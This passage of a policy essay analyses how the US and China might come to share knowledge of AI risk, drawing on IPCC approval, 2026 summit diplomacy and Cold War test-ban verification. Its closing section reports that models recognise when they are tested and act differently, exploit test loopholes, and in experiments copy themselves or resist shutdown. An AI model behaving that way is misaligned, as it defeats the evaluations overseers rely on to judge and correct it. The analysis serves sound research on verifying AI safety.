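Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a remark that is even harder to attribute to commercial motives. He said that Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks had given results similar to Anthropic's. An American developer gains little by vouching for a Chinese laboratory, and the two organisations answer to governments with different aims, so a shared motive is unlikely to explain the similar results. But because Aleksandrov's climate model was borrowed, a sceptic would want to know whether Shanghai AI Lab had designed its tests independently or adapted them from American ones.

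## Government approval and common knowledge

A government may overcome these suspicions and accept that a race is dangerous, but its rival also has to know this. Publishing a report shows each side only that the other has received it. Some people hope that a procedure like the IPCC's, in which governments approve findings together, would show more. If officials from Washington and Beijing met and approved the same sentence about AI, each government would at least know what the other had agreed to.

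### From nomination to approval

Governments are in charge at the beginning and end of an IPCC report, and scientists are in charge in between. There are six main steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses the authors.
3. The authors write a first draft, and other experts review it.
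4. The authors write a second draft and a draft of the summary. Experts and governments review both.
5. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.
6. Delegates meet for about a week and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

Authors attend the last meeting and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. The governments then "accept" the full report as a comprehensive and balanced account, without discussing it line by line.

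*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) draws lessons from this process for AI researchers. The Bureau chooses authors from the nominees by expertise, but also considers their country, gender, institution and discipline. These authors settle disagreements by discussion, not by voting. Where they remain unsure, they use fixed terms tied to probabilities, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 percent.

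The governments also work by consensus. If they can't reach it, the rules let them record their differing views, so no country has a formal veto. In practice, the session's chairs look for wording that nobody opposes, and one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours.

### What other governments learn

The approval sessions are closed to the press, but reporters from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* attend and report which delegations objected to what. The IPCC also publishes the earlier drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments. Once governments approve a summary, each knows that the others read every sentence and consented to it, and each knows that the others know this too. Their consent to the text is then common knowledge. The two international AI reports can't produce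 this common knowledge, because no government approves them.

A government can approve a summary without believing it, because approval means agreeing that the summary fairly reflects the full report. The government may still think the scientists are wrong, and it can even say so in public. In October 2018, governments meeting in Incheon, South Korea, approved the summary of a special report on global warming of 1.5 degrees Celsius. The American State Department responded that accepting the report did not mean that the United States endorsed its findings.

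Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. All four belonged to the panel that had approved the summary in October. Countries reached no consensus on either verb, and the conference instead welcomed the report's "timely completion".

The refusal in Katowice revealed more about the four governments than the approval in Incheon did. The report found that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030. A government that welcomed this finding in a negotiation over emissions might later face demands to act on it, so one that doubted the finding or disliked its implications had a reason to object. In Incheon, the same government could let the finding pass with little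 consequence.

A country's approval also gives other governments little evidence of what its next government will believe. In 2021 the United States and other governments approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, along with the UN climate convention and dozens of other bodies. American scientists can still write for the panel, and a group of American universities has organised to nominate them, but their government no longer takes part in approving the results.

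### How approval changes the text

The best-known change came in Madrid in 1995. The draft summary found an "appreciable" human influence on the climate, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected. After a long search for another adjective, the governments kept the finding but weakened "appreciable" to "discernible".

Governments cut more from a summary on reducing emissions when they met in Berlin in 2014. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates would approve the section on his subject only if the authors removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable, which meant deleting almost 75 percent of the section. Delegates also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because they feared other countries would use them in treaty negotiations. The full report kept the material, so anyone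 willing to read a long technical chapter could still find it.

Berlin was probably an extreme case. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, by Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), compared successive drafts of the IPCC's summaries and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer. Strong findings can also survive approval. Saudi Arabia belonged to the panel that approved "discernible" and, 26 years later, the much stronger "unequivocal", though the evidence had grown over that time.

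The pattern is discouraging for AI, because governments cut the most text where a finding affected their position relative to other governments. They fought more over how much each country emits than over the physics of warming. A summary on AI would have to include a finding on whether racing makes catastrophe more likely, which would bear directly on the policies of the two strongest states taking part.

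Dilution also makes approval less informative, because governments that mean to race become more likely to approve. In the earlier example, each state was 60 percent confident that its rival would pause and needed to be 63 percent confident to pause itself. Suppose every government that means to pause would accept a blunt sentence about the danger, and half of those that mean to race would object. If the rival accepts the sentence, confidence rises to 75 percent, and both can pause. If delegates soften the sentence until only one in 20 of the governments that mean to race would object, acceptance raises confidence only to about 61 percent, and both race.

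IPCC reports are also slow, usually taking about three years from the choice of authors to approval. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, as Bengio and colleagues reported, it grows about 35-fold in that time. At several sessions in 2024 and 2025, governments also failed to agree on when the IPCC's next reports should appear. Some wanted them ready for a review of national climate efforts in 2028, while others, including India and Saudi Arabia, thought that schedule too tight. The IPCC can work faster, however, and it finished the 1.5-degree report less than two years after choosing the authors.

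### Why agreement on the climate did not restrain emissions

Since the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, governments have approved a series of increasingly confident summaries, while the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent. Some governments did limit their emissions. The European Union, for example, has cut its greenhouse gas emissions by more than a third since 1990. But shared findings clearly did not make restraint the best choice for every large emitter.

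Every government can believe the climate science, and know that the others believe it, and still have no reason to cut emissions alone. Suppose a country suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage. Cutting one ton of emissions costs it $50 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, of which its own share is $10. The country loses $40 by cutting, whatever other countries do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If a new report convinces everyone that the damage is twice as large, the country's share rises to $20 and it still loses $30. The report would have to put the damage above $500 a ton for the country to gain by cutting alone.

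In the worked example for AI, a state that races bears its own loss in full in a catastrophe. Raising the risk from 5 to 15 percent therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Shared belief could do more for AI than it did for the climate, and the record on emissions does not show that an IPCC for AI would fail in the same way.

Other differences make the problem harder for AI than for climate. A country that cuts emissions alone pays more for energy, but it doesn't risk falling under a rival's power, as a country that pauses AI development alone might. Countries can also estimate each other's emissions from fuel statistics and satellites, so they depend less on knowing what other governments believe. A state deciding whether to pause AI development has to guess what its rival is doing in secret, so it would need to learn much more about the rival's beliefs from the rival's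 approval of a report. The climate record suggests it would learn little, since governments with very different plans approved the same sentences for three decades.

### Who could block a finding about AI

None of the existing AI bodies works like the IPCC.

| Body | Who nominates | Who writes | Who approves the text | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations; the Bureau then selects | The selected scientists | Governments, line by line for the summary | In practice, any determined government |
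| *International AI Safety Report* | About 30 countries and several international bodies nominate advisers | An independent team under the chair | The writers | No government |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Experts apply; the Secretary-General proposes 40 and the General Assembly appoints them | The 40 members | The members, by broad consensus | Members, if enough object; no government |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers invite participants | The participants | Those who sign | Nobody outside; a participant can decline to sign |
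| US–China official dialogue | Each government picks its own officials | Each government, in separate texts so far | Each government | Either government |

Government approval would publicly show that states accept an assessment's findings, but it would also dilute those findings and delay their publication. The AI bodies have chosen to remain independent, which is sensible for a fast-moving subject but leaves the fourth premise without support.

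Bommasani thinks the Safety Report gathers evidence well but does not bring the scientific community to agreement, and that no other body does so either. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take this on. More than 16,000 people attended it in person in 2024, so a consensus reached there would answer the complaint that organisers had chosen people who already agreed. He admits that the conference depends heavily on funding from AI companies and that visa problems keep some researchers away. Even if his proposal worked perfectly, Washington and Beijing would learn what scientists think but nothing new about each other.

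Governments could instead leave the scientists' text unchanged and publicly state, sentence by sentence, which findings they accept. Nobody would have to soften the findings, and a refusal to accept one would be informative. But a government could also say nothing, and its silence might mean doubt, caution about regulation or lack of interest.

Any of these procedures would need both states to take part. The United States has opposed the UN's AI panel and declined to endorse the latest Safety Report. China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated this position in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), but added that China would also talk to Washington directly. The bilateral talks are therefore the only official setting in 2026 where both governments have been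 willing to discuss the dangers.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's statement on 19 May that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, this confirmed earlier remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two sides therefore did not contradict each other, although only China included the agreement in its official account.

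The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying it was held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". This gave AI a regular place on the agenda, and it also made officials who negotiate tariffs responsible for the subject. Each side already suspected the other of using AI safety to gain an economic advantage, and holding the talks under a trade mechanism does little to remove that suspicion.

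Xi visited Washington later that month, and this time both governments published something on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which says the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed on a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same points in almost the same words.

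The only obvious difference between the two governments' statements is the name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use his term. Xinhua kept "AI", and the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows the limits of separate statements. The two governments could not jointly confirm that they had agreed on a word, and a claim that both feared a catastrophe would be far more sensitive.

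Where the September texts match, they make it common knowledge that the governments intend to talk about risks, but they don't show what either government thinks the risks are. Outside the texts, Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. A week after the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

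### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical result of the September meeting. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident with the other's AI system for an attack. Over time, it could also reveal something about what each government believes, because admitting an embarrassing failure goes against a government's interest. But if neither government used it, neither could tell whether the other had had no incidents or was hiding them.

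Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971 to reduce the risk of nuclear war might be a closer model for the channel than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some people compare it. The 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Because it specified which incidents to report, a failure to report one could count as a breach. The published accounts of the AI channel don't specify any, so a government could withhold almost anything without breaking a commitment.

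### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November, a week before the presidents met again in Shenzhen. In prepared remarks that appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Sharing test methods would be progress, because a government learns something about a rival's worries from what the rival tests for, but Bessent was describing only what the American side expected beforehand.

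The meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour, and the presidents also had trade, Taiwan and other disputes to discuss. Three days earlier, the American Commerce Department had restricted Chinese remote access to advanced chips. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not report a similar statement by Trump.

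On the American side, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. The same day, Trump told reporters that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

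VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account contains no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of what human involvement would require. A commander might have to confirm every strike, or might only have to approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

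In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower than the one Bessent described, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could see that the other had publicly accepted it. In 2026 the United States announced the broader commitment, while China published a general sentence about human control that is compatible with it. A Chinese general who wanted to keep autonomous weapons could truthfully say that his government had never published a promise to give them up.

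Trump's statements would also be hard for Beijing to interpret. The day before he warned that the technology might be too super, he told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that it was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Someone who wants a deal with one rival but no global rules could say all of this, and so could someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.

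Both governments now say that humans should stay in control of AI, which is the closest their official statements come to each other. But this wording is as ambiguous as the earlier Chinese calls for "controllable" AI, so the two governments can keep repeating it without learning whether they fear the same thing.

### A shared sentence about catastrophe

The published results of the three meetings in 2026 include no statement by both governments that AI, or a race to build it, could end in catastrophe. The closest they came was agreeing in September to exchange views on risks and benefits, without stating what those views are. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, so this could change.

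China and the United States had already signed such a sentence, however. In November 2023 both were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the British summit that commissioned the Safety Report. The declaration says that the most advanced AI models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Each state therefore saw the other publicly accept the same words about catastrophe three years before Shenzhen.

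Unsurprisingly, the declaration did not lead to restraint. Governments with very different estimates of the danger could all sign it. It did not say that racing would increase the danger, and signing it obliged nobody to slow down. It also came from an American administration that has since left office.

American and Soviet leaders went further when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985. They issued a single statement, under both leaders' authority, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It covered both sides' conduct as well as the danger, because it ruled out victory, the main reason anyone might have for starting such a war. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

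The sentence probably did not cause the treaty by itself. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and Reagan had disliked nuclear arms for years. The two sides also had decades of experience with each other's arsenals by then, and neither had to give up a weapon to agree to the sentence. An equivalent for AI would be a statement that nobody can win a race to systems that nobody can control. Trump declared in September that whoever wins AI wins, so he would have to contradict himself in public to sign it. Beijing would therefore learn more from his signature than from another promise to exchange views.

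## Evidence each side can check for itself

A government that learns of a rival's fears from a signature still has to trust the signer. It would need less trust if the rival shared evidence instead of conclusions and let the government's experts check it. Strategic discounting might then disappear, because a measurement that anyone can repeat gives the same result no matter who published it first.

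### When silence gives something away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed a speaker who can withhold the truth but cannot fake it. They studied sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do, but the argument also applies to rival states. Suppose American scientists have measured how dangerous an AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. Washington wants Beijing to be as alarmed as possible, so Beijing would discount a score announced without evidence. But this score comes with data that Chinese experts can check.

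If Washington says nothing, Beijing might assume an average score of 50. But Washington would do better to show any score above 50, so silence must mean a score below 50, or 25 on average. Washington would then gain by showing any score above 25, and so on down the scale, until it shows every score except zero. Beijing can therefore take silence as a sign that there is nothing alarming to show, because the same motive that makes Washington's unverifiable claims worthless would lead it to show any alarming result it had.

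The result holds only if Beijing knows that Washington has a score and showing it does Washington no harm. If Beijing thinks there is an even chance that nobody ran the test, Washington can hide any score below about 41 and pass for a government without results. If releasing the data would reveal secrets that Washington values as much as a 20-point rise in Beijing's alarm, Washington hides every score below 40. If it values them at more than 50 points, it shows nothing.

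To interpret Washington's silence about a test, Beijing must also know which way Washington wants to mislead it. A seller always wants the goods to look better, but Washington may want Beijing to believe both that AI is dangerous in general and that American systems are under control. Beijing then can't tell whether Washington withheld the result because it made AI look too safe or because it made American systems look poorly controlled.

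Finally, Beijing has to see all the results. Suppose a test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A government that runs 20 such tests on a harmless system has a 64 percent chance of at least one alarm, and it could truthfully publish that result and withhold the rest.

### Geneva, 1958

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to use shared evidence to settle a dispute over a nuclear test ban. The United States wanted a reliable way to detect secret tests before it agreed to a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out what they could detect. Premier Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he accepted the proposal in May 1958.

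From 1 July to 21 August, experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met colleagues from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania in Geneva. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes the three leading Americans as an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The United States had therefore not picked only people who already agreed.

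Evidence changed minds at the conference. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, the Soviet delegates first presented theoretical ranges at which instruments could detect the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements from real tests and found that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted their conclusions almost unchanged. Scoville attributes other concessions to a wish for agreement. The Soviet delegates resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, probably because they feared spying, but agreed after several weeks in which they seemed to be waiting for instructions from Moscow.

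Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because only seismic waves would reveal them and earthquakes produce similar waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations. The experts wanted at least five stations to record this first movement clearly. They could not rely on stations that the suspected country already ran, because swapping a few wires could make an explosion look like an earthquake (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

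American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of underground events as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT). The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which the experts expected to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Even with that network, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year might be mistaken for explosions of that size, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The delegates did not agree on who would decide when to inspect. Their seismic estimates were also weak because the delegates had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

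### The same readings, two answers

The United States set off several more underground explosions in October 1958, in a series called Hardtack II. On 5 January 1959, its chief negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the new data were discouraging. For an explosion of a given size, there might be ten to fifteen times as many similar earthquakes as the experts had thought. The planned network would meet its 90 percent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five or more.

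According to The Harvard Crimson (1959), the Soviet side refused to study the data for most of that year and called it an American attempt to sabotage the conference. The Soviets had some grounds for suspicion, since the Pentagon and the US Atomic Energy Commission both opposed a test ban. The commission had also announced earlier that no instrument more than 250 miles away had detected the Rainier test, and corrected the distance to about 2,300 miles only after scientists protested. Even the Crimson thought the US release of the new data looked deliberately misleading.

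The accusation was probably unfair to the American scientists. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records Fisk telling senior officials in private that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. The department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* shows that an American panel also looked that January for ways to improve the network without adding manned posts. Scientists who wanted the talks to fail would hardly have looked for such improvements. But Soviet leaders had no way of hearing what Fisk told the officials.

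Soviet experts finally discussed the data with American and British colleagues in November and December 1959. Barth reports that the two main delegations drew very different conclusions from the same explosions.

| Estimate | 1958 conference | American experts, 1959 | Soviet experts, 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | – | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than that | 10,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 |

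Much of the difference came from which readings each side used. At distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, layers inside the Earth weaken seismic waves. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out stations in and around this zone, which raised the average magnitude. The Americans insisted on using every station and accused him of distorting the numbers. Both choices had some scientific justification. Barth finds that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. He also finds no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists were insincere.

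Later research put the true value between the two estimates. Richards and Zavales give a 1981 formula under which a one-kiloton explosion at the American test site has a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between them. They also show that the overall American view of monitoring was far too pessimistic. An air force seismologist had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the real figure was clearly close to zero.

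The physicist Hans Bethe supported a test ban, which gave him an apparent motive to suppress evidence that tests could be hidden. He nevertheless joined Albert Latter, who opposed a ban, in presenting the Soviet delegates with a theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, attacked Latter's politics, asking "Why has he come here?" Fedorov's colleagues eventually conceded that the theory was valid on paper but said nobody had shown that it would work. Bethe's involvement should have reassured the Soviet delegates about the motives behind the theory.

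Americans were just as ready to dismiss Soviet claims. In March 1960 Soviet scientists set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Central Asia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion under American conditions. Latter had no way to check the report and rejected it because it came without confirming details. Richards and Zavales judge, from what seismologists learned later, that the two explosions would indeed have had about the same magnitude.

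Soviet experts could recalculate every figure from Hardtack II, but they could not repeat the experiment, because their country had not yet exploded a nuclear weapon underground. The two sides had not agreed beforehand which readings to count, or how to revise the 1958 conclusions if new data contradicted them. Their detailed specification for seismographs made matters worse, because the American instruments did not quite match it and Soviet delegates could dismiss the results on a technicality.

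The experts also had to estimate how many events the network would miss. Seismology could not settle how many missed events governments should accept, and the negotiators continued to argue over inspections. In 1963 the three nuclear powers in the talks banned all nuclear tests except those underground, which they exempted partly because they thought monitoring of them was inadequate. Countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, although by the late 1960s seismologists could detect them as well as the United States had demanded in 1963.

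### Seismometers beside the test sites

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that scientists from each country run seismic stations near the other's main nuclear test site. The two organisations signed an agreement six days later. They planned three stations in each country, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). University teams from California, Nevada and Colorado set up the first station in the Soviet Union on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. Their equipment met the specifications for a planned global network.

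The stations could measure how well the rock around the Soviet site carried seismic waves, which American experts had previously had to infer from a distance. The same explosion produces stronger waves in some rock than in other rock. With the formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the Soviet and Nevada sites, a Soviet test of 150 kilotons, the legal limit under a treaty signed in 1974, would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Someone who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would think the test was about 470 kilotons and accuse the Soviet Union of cheating.

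The Russian writers Amramina and Pilipenko credit the project with showing that American accusations of this kind were mistaken and with restarting stalled talks. They may overstate its influence, since the Soviet leadership wanted a test ban anyway, and a comprehensive treaty took another decade.

The project was also easy for sceptics to attack, because its organisers had announced the conclusion in advance. NRDC's stated purpose was to demonstrate that verification was not an obstacle to a test ban, and the American scientists who started the exchange wanted a ban. However, their motives could not change how the ground responded to a seismic wave, and scientists from both countries could examine the recordings. This made the evidence considerably better than the Soviet work on nuclear winter, which foreign scientists could not check on shared inputs.

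Access was uneven at first. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that American officials would not let Soviet scientists visit the equipment sites in the United States because the scientists did not represent their government. The Soviet Union was not testing that summer, so the first recordings captured no Soviet nuclear explosions. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Testing Verification* describes nine Soviet scientists setting up near the Nevada test site in 1988. In April that year, the two teams planned to monitor explosions of up to 15 tons of TNT there together. Unlike the Soviet experts of 1959, they would know the size of each charge and watch it go off.

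### Tests that a rival can repeat

A Chinese laboratory can run an American safety test on a Chinese AI model, whereas Soviet seismologists could not repeat the American Hardtack II nuclear tests themselves. If the model disables a shutdown mechanism, Chinese officials will learn this from their own scientists. They might still suspect that the Americans designed the test to give false alarms, but their experts could read its code and try it on a system they knew to be harmless.

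In the earlier example of a captured panel, the suspicious state barely changed its estimate of the risk after the panel's alarm. If its own scientists had run a test as accurate as an honest panel, and it had raised an alarm, the state's estimate would have risen to 13.5 percent, past the 10 percent threshold.

Rivals could use several kinds of evidence in this way, and each leaves something to trust.

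| Evidence | What a rival can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each side runs the same test on its own models | Its own results | The other side's results |
| Each side repeats published experiments on an open model | The whole experiment | That closed models behave similarly |
| Both sides test a model together | The results, and that the other side saw them | That the developer supplied the real model |
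| Each side reports serious incidents | Incidents that left traces outside the laboratory | That the other side reported the rest |

Open models are the most promising source of evidence that both sides can check, because experts in each country can download the same model and repeat the same experiment as often as they like. If the test is cheap and its result is clear, each government can predict what the other's experts will find without asking them. The evidence could then become close to common knowledge, though the conclusions each side draws from it would not. If a Chinese company had built the model, Beijing would also have little reason to suspect Americans of rigging it.

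Open models also now trail the best closed ones by only three to 12 months, depending on the capability, according to the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A dangerous behaviour that first appears in a closed American model may therefore soon appear in an open model that Chinese experts can examine for themselves, although criminals can download that model too.

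So far, joint testing has taken place between friendly governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites an exercise in which the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and a pilot in which the wider network of institutes used testing software from two of its members. If rivals tested a model together, each government would know what the other had seen, which it can't learn from tests in separate laboratories.

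Washington and Beijing could share incident reports through their new channel, especially if they adopted a common definition of an incident, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Other states can check a report more easily if the incident had a victim other than the AI developer, such as a hospital that an AI system attacked. If a system tried to escape and the developer stopped it, the developer may be the only one who knows.

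### What rivals can afford to share

A test can give a rival more than evidence of danger. Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation by four risks: it might advance the most powerful AI everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

By these criteria, they find two areas relatively easy for rivals. One is research on verification, such as a way to prove how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The other is writing common protocols, which includes incident standards and joint literature reviews like the *International AI Safety Report*. They find shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, but don't advise rivals to avoid either. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and the paper leaves assessing the benefits of each area to later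 work.

Sharing evidence instead of conclusions is difficult because the more persuasive evidence is also riskier to share. Literature reviews are easy to share because they mostly repeat what both sides can already read, but a suspicious government can easily discount them. Evaluations would be more persuasive, but they reveal more. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its full capabilities, and a rival can use the same methods to improve its own models. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as one such method, and some developers have since built it into their products. Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may also expose weak points in a country's defences. Rivals could safely share tests for biased or false answers, but they would learn little about catastrophe risk from them.

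Governments have turned down checks for similar reasons before. The United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept openness about AI in proportion to the danger they perceive. If so, the state that most needs persuading will be the least willing to take part, because it doesn't yet think the danger justifies that openness.

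Rivals can limit how much they reveal to each other. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Two governments could similarly report whether a model had exceeded an agreed threshold without giving its score. They could also share a test but keep their newest models' results private. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe a "double-blind" arrangement in which testers cannot access a model's parameters and the developer does not know which tests they are running. This prevents the developer from training the model to pass and the testers from stealing it. They say such infrastructure is possible, but most of it does not exist yet.

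The Singapore Consensus may also help rivals agree on tests before there are results to dispute. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition after a meeting in Singapore that May. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and researchers from a Chinese government think tank. The Singapore Consensus identifies "areas of mutual interest" in which competitors lose little by cooperating, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Its priorities include clear red lines for loss of control, agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, and common incident reporting.

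This support is broader than that for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but it is not independent of them, since all four scientists who convened the dialogues sit on the steering committee. The listed contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes but nobody from the American one. It is also easier to agree that a question deserves research than to accept an unwelcome answer.

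### Models that notice the test

An AI model may behave differently when someone is measuring it. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that this has made testing before release less reliable, and that models also exploit loopholes in tests. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested a model called Claude 4.6. The model wrote so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo could not treat the results as good evidence of how it would otherwise behave.

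When models can recognise tests, both alarms and reassuring results become weaker evidence. In the earlier example, an honest alarm was four times as likely if racing was very dangerous as if it wasn't. Suppose half the dangerous models that would have failed now recognise the test and behave well. An alarm is then only twice as likely, and it raises a state's estimate of the risk to 9.7 percent instead of 13.5, just short of the 10 percent threshold. A second independent alarm would take the estimate past the threshold, but two tests that a model recognises by the same clues are not independent.

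Researchers can remove clues that a model is being tested, look for signs of suspicion in its written reasoning, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. They can also make small changes to the model's internal workings and see whether hidden abilities appear. Outsiders can do this freely with an open model, which is another reason to begin with one. None of these methods can yet prove that a model has no dangerous ability. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave.

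A good test of today's models may also provide little evidence about later ones. The experts of 1958 had the same difficulty when they extrapolated from one small explosion to larger ones, and from Nevada rock to Soviet rock. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe recent experiments on models that copy themselves or resist being shut down as early evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. A government that thinks future safeguards will keep up with these abilities can accept all the results and still race to build more advanced AI.

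Repeating the tests on each new generation of models would give both sides a trend instead of a single result. They could also write down their predictions in advance. If Washington predicted that a certain behaviour would disappear as models improved, and Beijing predicted that it would become more common, testing the next generation would show which was right. The government that was wrong would have evidence against its own prediction, which is harder to blame on a rival.

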